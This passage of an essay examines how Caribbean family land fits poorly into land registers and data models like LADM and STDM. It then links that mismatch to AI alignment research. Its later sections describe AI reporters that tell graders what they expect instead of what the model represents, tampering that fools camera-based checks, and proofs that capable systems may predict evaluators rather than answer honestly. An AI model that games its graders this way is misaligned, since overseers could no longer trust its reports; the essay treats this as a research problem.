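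### Who loses under the custom

It is easy to make all this sound kinder than it is. Facey (2025) opens *Grandma's Hands*, a thesis based on fieldwork in Jamaica and Britain in the summer of 2025, with a note that she does not intend to romanticise.

Widows and widowers may be the clearest losers. In Besson's account, as Bethel summarises it, marriage gives no right to inherit. A woman who spends forty years on her husband's family land has no claim of her own when he dies. Her children do, so she depends on them to let her stay.

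Absent kin have rights in principle but may be unable to use them. In a letter to the Jamaica Observer (2025), a reader in Britain alleged that an uncle had tricked the reader's father into signing papers about the grandfather's land, then given some of it to his own daughters, who now pay the taxes. The uncle's side does not appear. If the story is true, the uncle engaged in crab antics by using documents to take land that the grandfather had wanted to keep in the family.

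Sometimes the relative in possession keeps everyone else out. A legal advice column in the Jamaica Observer (2016) answered a reader whose sister was doing this with property they had inherited from their mother. The columnist said that the sister had no right to exclude the others, and that they could ask a court to declare their equal interests. But going to court costs money, and the sister already has the house. The columnist added that she could not recover the cost of permanent work she had done there without asking. That protects the other heirs from paying for work they didn't agree to, but it also discourages any one heir from making repairs.

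The law of adverse possession adds to the danger by letting someone who has occupied land for long enough without the owner's permission claim it as their own. The Gleaner's *Land grab fears* (2026) reported several current disputes in Jamaica, though not specifically over family land. One owner said he had missed a single year's property tax and that a rival had paid it to strengthen a claim. He has since lodged a caveat, which blocks any dealings in the land until the dispute is settled. A cousin in Bradford might be able to lodge one too, if she heard about the claim in time.

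Families argue in both systems at once. In a Supreme Court of Jamaica case between two members of the Watkis family, a woman claimed the land through the estate of her uncle. He had obtained letters of administration, which give legal authority to manage a dead person's property. Vivian Watkis claimed the land through his great-grandmother, whom he described as one of the original owners, and said he had lived there all his life. He relied on inheritance or, failing that, adverse possession. By custom, descent alone would have given him a right to live there but not to evict his relatives.

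Another case, the Supreme Court of Jamaica's *Markland v Nembhard* (2023), raised the question of whether someone who first moved in under a family arrangement can later gain title by possession. The answer matters because family land depends on relatives letting one another live on it. If a family could eventually lose the land by letting a cousin stay, they would have good reason to refuse her.

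We can't tell from these cases how often the custom fails, because newspapers and courts hear mostly from families who have fallen out. In Searchlight's *This land is ours!* (2017), a columnist recalls from a childhood in Saint Vincent that many of the local court's land cases were between relatives. But a family has no reason to go to court when a cousin comes home and builds a house without trouble. A model that learned about family land from judgments, as it would under Nay's proposal, would learn mostly about disputes.

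### How a corrected dataset can still be wrong

Suppose the registrar accepts the ethnographers' case and adds "family land" to the permitted values, and a developer relabels the training data to match. Someone has to define the new label, and the definition must include a rule that coders can apply routinely to many files.

If the rule follows Besson, all living descendants have equal rights and nobody may sell. A relief agency using the old record for the invented parcel would have looked for one dead woman. With the new label, it would look for 27 people and wait until they all agreed. But the family may let the five residents decide and tell the others afterwards, in which case the label would fit Besson's definition and the agency would still ask the wrong people. On a Bahamian estate, the label might understate the residents' rights, and where one sister has locked the gate, it would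 list rights that the other descendants cannot use.

Different definitions also produce different models. Suppose two coders label the same 100 parcels, all with identical features, such as several houses and a very old entry in the register. One counts land as family land if the occupants trace it to a common ancestor, and labels 90 parcels that way. The other also requires that an absent relative has used the land in the past ten years, and labels 50 that way. A classifier trained on the first set of labels would give such parcels a 0.9 probability of being family land, and one trained on the second would give them 0.5.

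This would be a second ontology mismatch, between tenure as people practise it and the ethnographer's description of it. It is probably smaller than the first, since Besson's account is much closer to what Jamaican villagers do than "tenants in common" is, but it may be harder to notice. People in Jamaica, Guyana and the Bahamas have their own names for how they hold land, and scholars decided that these were one thing. GLTN used an even broader category, customary tenure, which included family land, minors' property and land occupied by Indigenous groups. A developer who sees "family land" in a dataset may take it for the family's own description when it is a coder's interpretation of an anthropologist's account.

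## The case for a richer schema

The label "family land" has to cover who belongs to the family, what each relative may do with the land, and whether anyone may sell it. People who design land-information systems would rather record these facts separately. In their view, the clerk in the invented example described the family badly because the form had only four fields, and the same clerk could have described it accurately on a better form.

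Their best-known design is the Land Administration Domain Model (LADM), an international standard for land records. The International Federation of Surveyors (FIG) began the work, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2012 as ISO 19152. According to FIG's *A Major Milestone for Global Land Administration* (2026), more than 50 countries have adopted or adapted that edition. The second edition has five parts so far, and work has begun on a sixth, about implementation. The part on land registration appeared in May 2025.

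ISO's *Geographic information — Land Administration Domain Model (LADM)* (2025) presents the LADM as a formal language for describing existing land systems, and calls its shared vocabulary "an ontology". The model is neither software nor law, and countries can add their own fields and categories.

### How the two models work

The LADM has four basic kinds of entry:

- A **party** is a person or organisation with a role in land administration. A company, a tribe or a church can be a party.
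- A **right, restriction or responsibility** is something a party may do, must not do or must do. It can be formal or informal.
- A **spatial unit** is an area of land or water. A surveyor can map it precisely, but a description such as "from this tree to that river" is also allowed.
- A **basic administrative unit** groups the spatial units to which the same rights apply, such as a flat and its garage.

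*LADM in the Classroom* (Lemmen, Chipofya and colleagues, 2025) teaches the model with an invented municipality called Waterriver. Two of its residents, Elisabeth and Thomas, each own a share of the same three parcels, and the database has a row for each share. It stores shares as fractions because three shares of 33.3% do not add up to a whole. This is ordinary co-ownership, and it would still give each of the invented family's 27 great-grandchildren a 1/27 share.

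The Social Tenure Domain Model (STDM) is a simpler version for places where many people have no legal title. It leaves out the administrative unit and links a party directly to a spatial unit through a "social tenure relationship", meaning any relationship to the land that the community accepts as legitimate. As evidence, a tax receipt can replace a deed, a sketch or photograph can replace a survey plan, and neighbours can confirm a claim that a lawyer would otherwise check.

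ISO included the STDM only as an illustrative annex in a 2011 draft of the LADM standard, but made it a binding annex in 2025. The OGC, a standards body for geographic data, reported in 2024 that UN-Habitat was using the STDM in 17 countries. UN-Habitat's *Understanding the evolution and significance of the Social Tenure Domain Model (STDM)* presents the model as a complement to conventional land records.

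### Encoding the invented parcel

Suppose a registrar enters the invented parcel in the LADM and a researcher enters it in the STDM. This is one reasonable way to do it:

| Fact about the family | LADM | STDM |
|---|---|---|
| The land | Two spatial units: the house and garden land, and the burial ground | The same, or a single point on an aerial photograph |
| The 27 great-grandchildren | One group party, with or without a list of members | The same |
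| Equal use without shares | One customary right that the group holds | One "family land" relationship |
| The right to return, build, take fruit or be buried | A separate right for each | A separate relationship for each |
| The ban on sale | A restriction on the land | Part of the definition of "family land", or an attached document |
| Children not yet born | No entry, unless the group has a rule of membership | The same |

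The group party solves the problem of shares by letting the register treat several people as one holder. The family has one right to the whole parcel, and no member needs a fraction of it. If the registrar gave the right to 27 people separately, each would need a fraction.

But the registrar still has to decide how to describe the group. A list of 27 names would help the cousin in Bradford, who could point to her own entry, but it would be out of date after the next birth or death. ISO's 2011 draft also allows an organisation to be a party without identifying every member. An entry for "all descendants" of the first holder would stay correct for generations, but a relief agency could not use it to find out whom to call.

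Unborn heirs can enter the record only through a rule like this. Neither model has a basic category for descent, although a country could add a field for each person's parents and have a program list the heirs. *Key Considerations for the Adaptation of the STDM* (Griffith-Charles, Lalloo and Browne, 2013) includes a similar rule in a plan for the Eastern Caribbean. Barbuda's residents own its land in common, and under the plan a person would prove membership with a document showing birth on the island. A great-grandchild in the invented family would need three birth certificates, one for each generation, and a certificate that named no father could leave the descent unproven.

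The right to return is easier to record. The registrar could enter a right to live and build on the land, a right to take fruit and a right of burial. That makes three entries if the family holds the rights together, or 81 if each of the 27 members holds them separately. Separate entries would suit a family whose members have different rights, such as a Bahamian family in which residents have a stronger claim. The burial ground needs its own administrative unit, because the rights in a unit must apply to all of it. This unit can overlap with a larger one that covers the whole parcel.

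The LADM can record the ban on sale as a restriction on the land without naming anyone who benefits from it, which suits a rule that partly protects people who have not been born yet. But recording the ban doesn't stop a sale. The 2011 draft excludes national land law and administrative procedures from its scope, so only the country's law can make the restriction binding on a buyer.

The LADM can also show how long the old entry was wrong. Suppose the first holder died in 1950 and the registrar found out in 2026. The general part of the ISO standard (2024) added separate dates for a change in the world and a change in the database, so the record could show the 76-year gap. A developer could use these dates to leave stale rows out of training data. But somebody still has to report the death. Lemmen and colleagues write that in principle every change to the database needs a source document,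 and families who deal informally in land produce few of these.

The STDM also has a field for what a community thinks its land is worth. In another of Lemmen and colleagues' invented examples, the people of Grassy Woods enter an infinite value for a forest that contains their graveyard. The invented family could do the same for its burial ground, and a valuer would then at least know that the sale price leaves something out.

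A richer list of categories can still force a bad choice. The Eastern Caribbean plan has three codes for family land. The first is for rights that pass through both men and women, the second is for rights that pass through "lateral descent lines" from the original purchasers, and the third is for family land that is in a formal register but still follows family rules. The invented parcel fits the first and the third. If the form accepts only one code, the clerk has to leave out either how the family inherits or that the land has a title. This is a smaller error than recording the family as "tenants in common", but it has the same cause.

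### Gardens, clans and firewood

Family land is fairly simple compared with some customary systems. In *Customary Land Tenure in the LADM*, Chipofya, Morales and colleagues tried to encode the garden tenure of the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, as the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski described it in *Coral Gardens and Their Magic* (1935). Rights to farmland, a place to live, and titles all depended on clan membership.

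Each year, a gardening council reallotted plots to families according to their needs and capacity. Chipofya and colleagues represent these changes with dated versions of the record, in which the plot stays the same while one family's right to it ends and another's begins. A training set built from a single year's records would make these temporary rights look permanent.

The harvest is harder to represent. Much of what one group grew went to another group's food stores, so a record of who farmed each plot would not show who benefited from it. Chipofya and colleagues separate the stable allocation of land from production, consumption and the distribution of food. An ordinary register is designed on the assumption that whoever holds the right also gets most of the benefit.

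The rules on marriage and residence also guaranteed people a dwelling without specifying its location. Chipofya and colleagues explore using the basic administrative unit for such changing relationships. It is a natural choice because the LADM allows a unit with no mapped land. The cousin in Bradford has a similar right, since nobody will choose her house site until she comes home.

This exercise is good evidence that the LADM can express more than freehold and leasehold. But Chipofya and colleagues encoded a book, so they tested the model against one anthropologist's account rather than what the islanders would have said. The encoding also required specialists, and a registrar with hundreds of files might not be able to take the same care.

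Some rights depend on other rights. In Grassy Basin, next to Grassy Woods, farmers grow tobacco and need firewood to cure the leaves. Whoever farms a certain plot may therefore take wood from the neighbours' forest. Lemmen and colleagues encode this by treating the plot as a party that holds the right to the wood. When one farmer leases the plot to another, the tenant also gets the right to take wood.

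A different approach is to let each community keep its own vocabulary and translate it afterwards. *Local Domain Models for Land Tenure Documentation* (Chipofya, Karamesouti and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate model of local concepts and connects it to the LADM through an "Adaptor Model", which can express rights that apply only under certain conditions. Chipofya and Karamesouti report that a panel of land administration experts found the approach suitable for a case in Kenya. That is encouraging, but experts can judge whether the translation works technically better than they can judge whether the people concerned would recognise their own rules in it.

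Translation can go wrong even when the words are familiar. *Modelling Customary Land Tenure in relation to the National Land Administration model* (Asanga, 2019) compares custom in Northwest Cameroon with the country's official system. Under custom, a household generally owns its farm plot. Under national law, people who have not registered their land generally have only a right to use it. A translation table that matched the customary term to the legal one would record customary owners as users. *The governance of global land sector semantic resources* (Stubkjær, Whittal and colleagues, 2025) adds that the LADM's vocabulary is in English and that translation can cause confusion, especially where a term was already poorly defined. It recommends supplementing the vocabulary with multilingual thesauri of land terms.

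### A register designed for Tobago

Sunil Lalloo took a more direct approach and designed a record for family land itself. For his thesis, *Family Land in Tobago*, he studied how families there govern their land and then built a system to record their rights. Its conceptual model sets out the kinds of people, land and rights involved and how they relate, and its logical model turns these into a structure that a database can use. Lalloo intended the system for the wider Caribbean as well as Tobago.

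Building a new register makes sense only if the tenure is likely to last. Lalloo and Griffith-Charles therefore studied what helps family land last in Tobago, drawing on research into how groups manage shared resources. They list ten factors, including parcel size, how relatives settle disputes, how secure they feel, whether the land can provide credit, and whether the family wants formal recognition. They conclude that a new formal register is justified.

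The list also shows where a better schema stops helping. Recording the size of a parcel does not make an acre and a half large enough for 81 people. And a family that does not want the state to recognise its land probably won't fill in the form, however well it is designed.

### The pilots in Saint Lucia and Saint Vincent

Pilot projects have tested the STDM on Caribbean family land. *Documenting Experiences on STDM Piloting in Saint Lucia* (Griffith-Charles, Mohammed and Lalloo, 2016) describes these pilots, which grew out of a project in which the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States drew up land policy guidelines with help from Australia's aid agency and UN-Habitat. The pilots covered 94 squatter households at three sites and 63 households on family land. The family land households were in Praslin, a farming and fishing community in Saint Lucia (32), and in Layou (17) and La Croix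 (14) in Saint Vincent.

Praslin looks much like the invented parcel. The occupiers were fifth- to seventh-generation heirs of the original purchasers, and one family said it had been there for 160 years. The titles still named the ancestors, even though Saint Lucia had carried out a national titling programme in the 1980s. In one case, the only later entry recorded the transfer of an ancestor's estate to his ten children, who had also died long ago.

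Government staff interviewed the squatters, but families on family land were reluctant to take part when state agencies approached them. They were more comfortable with researchers from outside the state, who interviewed them instead. The squatters had more to gain from talking to officials. Those in La Panse, a settlement in Saint Lucia's capital, hoped the survey would lead the government to legalise their homes.

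The fieldwork took two or three investigators a week or two in each settlement. They asked occupants to answer a questionnaire, then found each house on an aerial photograph, traced its outline on a computer and linked the outline to the answers. This cost much less than a full land survey, and Griffith-Charles and colleagues suggest that an approximate record of every household would be more useful at first than a precise record of a few.

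But a survey of occupied houses is a poor way to find absent kin, because a cousin in Bradford has no house on the land to trace and is not there to answer questions. Griffith-Charles and colleagues wanted the record to include absent relatives, and warned that occupants might exaggerate their own claims. They recommended giving notice over a long period and publishing the results so that others could object. Without these steps, a model trained on the data could learn that the people living on the land are the only ones with rights in it.

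The software was also less flexible than the STDM's design. The team wanted separate profiles for family land and squatting, but the program allowed only one profile at a time, and creating another apparently erased the data already entered. The tool for linking people to land worked only with the unedited default profile. The developers had originally designed the application around tenure in several African countries. Some changes took effect only after the team restarted the computer, sometimes several times.

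Griffith-Charles and colleagues blamed some of this on an unstable early version and expected later versions to fix it, so the problem does not count heavily against the STDM as an idea. It matters more for anyone who wants to use the records as training data. A squatter and an heir may live in similar houses and both lack a deed, but the squatter occupies somebody else's land, while the heir inherited a right. If the software puts both into the same profile, a developer needs some other field to tell them apart.

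Most of the families thought that recording their occupancy would be harmless, but they doubted that it would protect them from powerful relatives. One occupant in Saint Vincent refused to give any personal information. Another respondent cried while describing the need for more security within the family. Younger adults knew that if a dispute went to court, the oldest living descendants would probably have the strongest claim. Some people also distrusted community record-keeping unless they could control the data themselves.

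For squatters, the main threat is eviction by the landowner, and evidence of long occupation may help them. On family land, the threat can come from a cousin who appears in the same record. Listing two cousins as members of the group does not determine which of them may lock the gate. State officials were disappointed that the STDM could not settle conflicts, and Griffith-Charles and colleagues agree that settling them would take new policy or law, or help such as mediation.

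They saw more promise in disaster relief. If a hurricane destroyed a settlement, a recent record of who had lived where could help re-establish people's rights, as long as a copy was kept somewhere safe. Jamaican officials needed something close to this after Hurricane Melissa, and even an incomplete list of heirs would still have been better than the name of one woman who had died.

Griffith-Charles (2021), in *Application of FFPLA to Achieve Economically Beneficial Outcomes Post Disaster*, calls the pilots successful but reports that neither country had extended the system to other communities by 2021. She notes that many land projects in the Caribbean end after the pilot because the state has no money to continue. Informal plots are also scattered among formal ones on these small islands, so communities would need a lot of state support to run their own records, which is awkward for families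 who would rather not deal with the state.

A better schema also wouldn't help much where authorities disagree. *Bridging the municipal-traditional authority divide* (Hull and Makura-Paradza, 2026) found that municipalities and traditional authorities in South Africa's former homelands allocate land without coordinating, which produces inconsistent data. The LADM could store both versions, but someone would still have to decide between them.

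### Does recording a right change it?

The designers usually answer the worry that a record will freeze or distort custom by saying that the model describes how people hold land and does not prescribe how they should hold it. Griffith-Charles, Lalloo and Browne call the STDM "descriptive and not prescriptive", and ISO's 2025 document makes the same claim for the LADM. On this view, if the family changes its rules, the registrar can change the entry.

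This is a fair defence of a data model, but a weaker defence of a state register that uses one. ISO says that the purpose of registering a recognised right is to give it a certain legal meaning. Griffith-Charles and colleagues write that a society must agree which kinds of occupation are legitimate before anyone enters data in the STDM. At their meetings, people questioned words such as "squatting" and "land rights".

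Even preparing to make a record can change what people do. Officials told the researchers that, after a visit to a squatter settlement to plan its legalisation, people built ten new homes there over the next weekend in the hope of benefiting. Families on family land could react similarly, for example by hurrying to build a house before the surveyor arrives.

Custom may also be less consistent than a database requires. Goddard, writing about the Motu-Koita people, notes that courts in Papua New Guinea accept oral history and even legends as evidence in land cases. But legal scholars generally regard custom as fluid, while consistency is preferred in law, and Goddard argues that paradoxes are inevitable when the two interact.

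Suppose one cousin in the invented family comes home and builds without asking, and nobody minds. The next year another cousin does the same, and everyone is furious because he has taken the only flat ground. The family may see no contradiction, but a field called "consent required" accepts only yes or no. Whichever the clerk enters, a relative could later cite it in court as the family's rule.

The stakes are higher when outsiders want to buy the land. Hull, Whittal and Kingwill (2024) warn in *What Is Land Administration?* that moving people from customary to conventional systems can weaken the support they already have and leave them less secure, especially once the land is open to the market. The designers could reply that having no record also changes rights, because it favours whichever relative has a tax receipt or a lawyer. Which risk is greater probably depends on how courts and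 officials treat the record.

The LADM can reduce the damage because it allows rights to overlap or conflict, and each entry can have a date and a source. The register could record that on a certain day the five residents said returning relatives must ask first, and that two cousins abroad disagreed, instead of "consent required: yes". This would be a more accurate record of family land, but it would be awkward to train a classifier on, because the usual method needs one correct label for each parcel.

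## The case that capable models learn more than their labels

A model may not need a correct label for every parcel to learn something about how families hold land. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict next year's aerial photographs of Jamaican villages. On some plots, another house appears every few years as relatives come home, and nobody builds over the graves. Treating these plots as a group would help the model predict where the next house will go, even though its training data has no label for family land. If the developer then limits the model's output to the register's four types of holding, it might still classify these plots as "tenants in common", but the grouping could remain in its internal numbers.

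Some AI alignment researchers expect that capable models will often learn facts their labels leave out. They argue that a model will represent such facts when they help it predict something else. If they are right, the main problem is getting the model to report what it represents, which depends on how people question it and grade its answers.

*Asking without Telling* (2020) found unlabelled distinctions of this kind in BERT and ELMo, two early language models. A small classifier was trained to answer a yes-or-no question from a language model's internal representations by first sorting each example into one of several unnamed groups. Some groups matched distinctions missing from the human labels, such as one between large and small numbers. BERT and ELMo had already learned from a great deal of text, so the labels were not their only source of information. A model trained only on the invented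 register's four fields has no other source, so it may not have learned anything beyond them.

### Ontological crises

An AI system may later adopt a better ontology than the one its designers used to define its goal. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, a system that uses classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If its designers replace classical physics with quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The system's goal would then be about things that are missing from its model of the world.

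One way to avoid a crisis when the ontology changes is to define the goal by the system's sensor readings, which stay the same. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and a reading is only a proxy for it. A relief agency's system could likewise aim for "a signature from the registered owner", but then a cousin who had tricked her way onto the title could sign for everyone.

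De Blanc proposed translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the old goal. If *U* is the old scoring rule and φ is the translation, the score of a new state *s* is:

*U*(φ(*s*))

The translation can give several old states different probabilities, and the score is then an average. To find φ, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

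De Blanc tried this on a system whose goal is to stand on the rightmost square of a corridor. The system starts with a model of the corridor that has four squares, then replaces it with a correct one that has five. The best translation between the two models matches the ends of the corridor and splits the middle square of the five about evenly between the two middle squares of the four. The system therefore still aims for the right-hand end, as most people would want.

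This case is easy because the system can detect when it reaches an end. But translating the middle square into the old model and back recovers it only about 28% of the time.

Translating land ownership into the register's categories can lose more information. Suppose the relief agency's system has the goal of building only with the consent of every owner, as the register defines owners. It then learns how two families, each with 27 heirs, make decisions. In one, the five residents decide and tell the others later. In the other, all 27 heirs must agree. Both families translate into 27 tenants in common with 1/27 each, so the system would ask 27 people in both cases, and the first family would wait months for a house that nobody opposed. The translation is correct, but the old goal doesn't account for the difference in how the families decide, which matters to them.

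De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and it works only for small models with a finite number of states. He also noted that people face ontological crises, and suggested studying how they reinterpret their values. A registrar who learns that a family has no "owner" in the register's sense faces such a crisis, and has to ask what the rule about owners was for.

### Two ways to answer a question

A system with a better ontology than its users is of little help if it can't answer them in their own terms. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a way to train a model to report information that it uses to make predictions but does not state.

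Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A model called the predictor takes the camera's view and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it on the camera. The predictor probably has to represent the tampering somewhere to predict that picture correctly. Developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to grade with confidence.

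At least two kinds of reporter could do well in this training:

- A **direct translator** converts the predictor's own picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
- A **human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

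The direct translator and the human simulator both answer correctly as long as the video does not fool the person. After a perfect theft, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". When the predictor works by inference in a probabilistic model, Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the right translation ontology identification. They also note that if the human graders make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake.

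Christiano and colleagues do not discuss land, so the following application of their argument to the invented parcel is this report's own, and its numbers are made up.

Suppose a model has learned from photographs, ethnographies and court records as well as the register, and represents how each family makes decisions. A developer adds a reporter to answer the question "Who can agree to a new house here?" Registry clerks, who see only the register, grade the answers. A clerk simulator would name the dead woman listed in the register, and the clerks would mark this as right. A practice reporter, which translates what the model represents, would be marked wrong for naming the five residents who decide.

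The training set has 100 parcels. For 70 of them, the registered owner is alive and makes the decisions, so both reporters give the same answer. The other 30 are family land.

| Who grades the answers | Clerk simulator | Practice reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks grade all 100 parcels | 100 | 70 |
| Clerks grade only the 70 ordinary parcels | 70 | 70 |
| Families grade 10 of the family parcels, clerks the rest | 90 | 80 |
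| Families grade 20 of the family parcels, clerks the rest | 80 | 90 |

The two reporters score the same only on parcels where the register matches the practice. Each family parcel that a clerk grades moves training towards the clerk simulator. If those parcels are left out, training favours neither reporter, and the difference between them appears only when somebody asks about family land. The practice reporter scores higher once families accurately grade more than 15 of their 30 parcels.

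Another reporter could score even higher by predicting what each grader will accept. If it could tell whether a clerk or a family was grading, it could give the answer that grader would mark as correct. But it would also learn to repeat the families' mistakes and lies. For example, if a sister who has locked the gate grades the answers for her family, the reporter would learn to leave her brothers out of its answers.

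Christiano and colleagues considered a similar change of graders for the vault. Someone who deliberately tampers with the camera knows what happened, so they could label the result instead of a person watching the video. But a reporter could still get perfect marks by reasoning as well as possible with human concepts, then fail when the AI tampered in a way no human understood.

Whether the diamond is in the vault doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but a family's rule about its land depends partly on what the family accepts. If all 27 heirs would say that a returning cousin may build, there may be little more to the rule than their agreement. A reporter that predicted the whole family's answer would therefore come close to reporting the practice.

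### Can training favour the honest reporter?

Christiano and colleagues also looked for ways to distinguish the reporters without grades. One was to penalise complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But if the predictor is very large and uses unfamiliar concepts, the dictionary could be more complicated than the model of the human. For the invented parcel, the penalty would probably do harm, because a reporter may be able to predict the clerk's answer just by copying the owner field.

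Comparing answers across parcels seems more promising. Suppose two neighbouring plots have similar houses, graves and family histories, but one register entry names a dead ancestor and the other names 27 living heirs. If a reporter's answers follow the difference between the entries, it is probably predicting what the clerk would record. Christiano and colleagues proposed a similar consistency check for the vault, although they gave a counterexample to it too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could still earn the reward by using that state to choose at random among the possibilities that fit what a person can see.

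In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. They then consider "robustly capable" systems, which make the best possible choice however their environment changes, and prove two results:

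- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system will predict the evaluator instead of answering honestly.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a system that predicts the evaluator. This holds for any training method that has no preference among robustly capable systems.

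Registry clerks' errors illustrate the first result. A model can't predict when a clerk will mistype a name, but it can learn a clerk's rule of entering every family as tenants in common. Real models are not robustly capable in this strict sense, so some may answer honestly anyway. The second result shows only that a bad outcome is possible, and it does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals instead of judging it by its answers.

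Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system use the same set of variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside. Their results therefore apply better to the out-of-date name than to the missing field. The clerk and the model can both represent an owner, but the clerk has no variable for a cousin's right to return. Friedl and colleagues also raise the reverse problem of what an honest answer would be when the question concerns something the system's own model does not represent.

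*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a different approach, in which developers train a language model under oversight of varying quality and tell it which quality applies. People using the model then ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. For land, a developer could mark some grades as coming from a clerk with a register and others as coming from a researcher who had interviewed the family, then ask for an answer that would satisfy someone who knew everything about the parcel. The model would have to extrapolate, because no such person graded it. If the method chooses models only by their answers, Friedl and colleagues' theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but the method could still make honest answers more common.

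### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A direct translator can work only if the model represents family land in a form that someone could translate. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. An abstraction, in this sense, is a short summary that leaves out most of the detail. In the interview AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), the independent researcher John Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts:

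- Many kinds of minds will settle on roughly the same abstractions of the physical world.
- Humans mostly use these abstractions.
- They come mostly from information that stays relevant far away.

Six numbers are enough to describe where a water bottle is and which way it points, so someone across the room can ignore the details of its many particles. Similarly, a cousin in Bradford knows that she may come home, even if she doesn't know exactly where the family's boundary runs or who planted the breadfruit tree.

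Wentworth supports the hypothesis by pointing to how babies learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples, although there are vastly many ways to sort pictures into apples and everything else. Even with ten black-and-white pixels, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible pictures and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them into two groups. A baby must therefore start with some idea of which groups are worth naming. This is good evidence that humans share expectations about concepts, but weaker evidence that a neural network shares them.

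In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when such a translation is certain to exist. Their two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each learner's variable must fully account for the connection between the two parts, so that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. Alice can then be sure that Bob's variable contains all the information in hers only if each part alone reveals the value of hers.

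The temperature of a gas in a closed container roughly qualifies. It can be estimated from any reasonably large piece of the gas, and once it is known, the detailed movements in one piece give almost no information about those in a distant piece. The result also holds approximately. For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first round, compared with 1 bit if both were equally likely.

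A custom that many families share could qualify in the same way. Suppose a learner observes 1,000 inheritances in Jamaican villages and splits them in half. If daughters and sons inherit equally in nearly all of them, either half would reveal the rule. Once the learner knew the rule, one half would add little to its predictions about the other. A single family is weaker evidence, because a few deaths may not show whether every descendant counts as an heir.

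But Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies only if both learners make the same predictions about the same things. A clerk sees entries in a register, while the family sees who builds and who objects, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that either one's concepts will translate into the other's.

### What follows if it holds or fails

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth contrasts his view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects powerful AI to think in concepts alien to humans. If Yudkowsky is right, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the system, so the system could not represent what instructions meant or reliably follow them. A system that valued humans might value its own version of "humans" and replace real people with something that fitted that version better. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be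 reasonable in that case. If natural abstraction works, most human concepts have reasonably short translations, and many technical approaches to alignment become possible. He gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being right about this.

A similar difference applies to the invented parcel, though less is at stake. If the hypothesis holds, a capable model that has learned enough about village life probably has a concept close to family land, and the task is to find it. If the hypothesis is wrong, the model might predict new houses very well using concepts that no villager or clerk would recognise.

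*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners share concepts mainly because they are similar to each other. It describes a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for black squares in the middle and white squares around the edge. If both have limited memory, the first would probably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "middle" and "edge", although they play on the same grid. A tax collector and a farmer might likewise divide the same village differently, because the tax collector wants to know who pays and the farmer where she may plant.

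A commenter on the essay agreed that learners need mostly the same environment before their concepts converge, but argued that very capable learners should converge even if their aims differ, and that the hypothesis is false if they don't. So neither side would expect a model that sees only the register to learn the concept of family land. They would disagree about whether a model trained to collect taxes would learn it after seeing plenty of village life.

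The critical review *Natural Abstractions* separates the claim that many systems learn similar concepts from Wentworth's mathematical account of those concepts. Evidence for one need not support the other. For example, Wentworth and Lorell cite research suggesting that different modern neural networks develop similar internal representations. This supports the first claim, but critics would expect the same result because many of those networks have similar designs and learn from overlapping data.

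### Concepts that people create by agreement

Ownership, unlike temperature, depends on what people think. Land can change hands without looking any different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology*, Samuel Pufendorf based law and language on conventions in the seventeenth century, and argued that people can follow a convention they never explicitly agreed to. David Hume later applied the idea of convention to property, money and promises, among other things.

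The natural abstraction hypothesis may still apply to ownership. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that many philosophers have accepted natural kinds, or real groupings, among social phenomena such as money. Agreements also have observable effects. If a family believes that a cousin is allowed to come home, she can build a house and nobody calls the police, so knowing about that belief helps a model predict new houses. Knowing the clerk's beliefs is useful too, because a registered title affects who gets a mortgage and whom a court evicts. A capable model might therefore represent both the registered owner and the people the family allows to build, but the question "Who owns this parcel?" would not specify which to report.

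A concept like ownership involves two kinds of information. *Social Ontology* (Epstein, 2025), which uses property as one of its main examples, separates theories of how people construct a social category from theories of what they have constructed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction for legal categories. In the invented family, repeated practice maintains the category of heir, and descent from the first holder makes someone an heir. A model could learn to list the heirs correctly without learning that the list depends on what the family accepts. Such a model would keep giving the old list if the family changed its rule.

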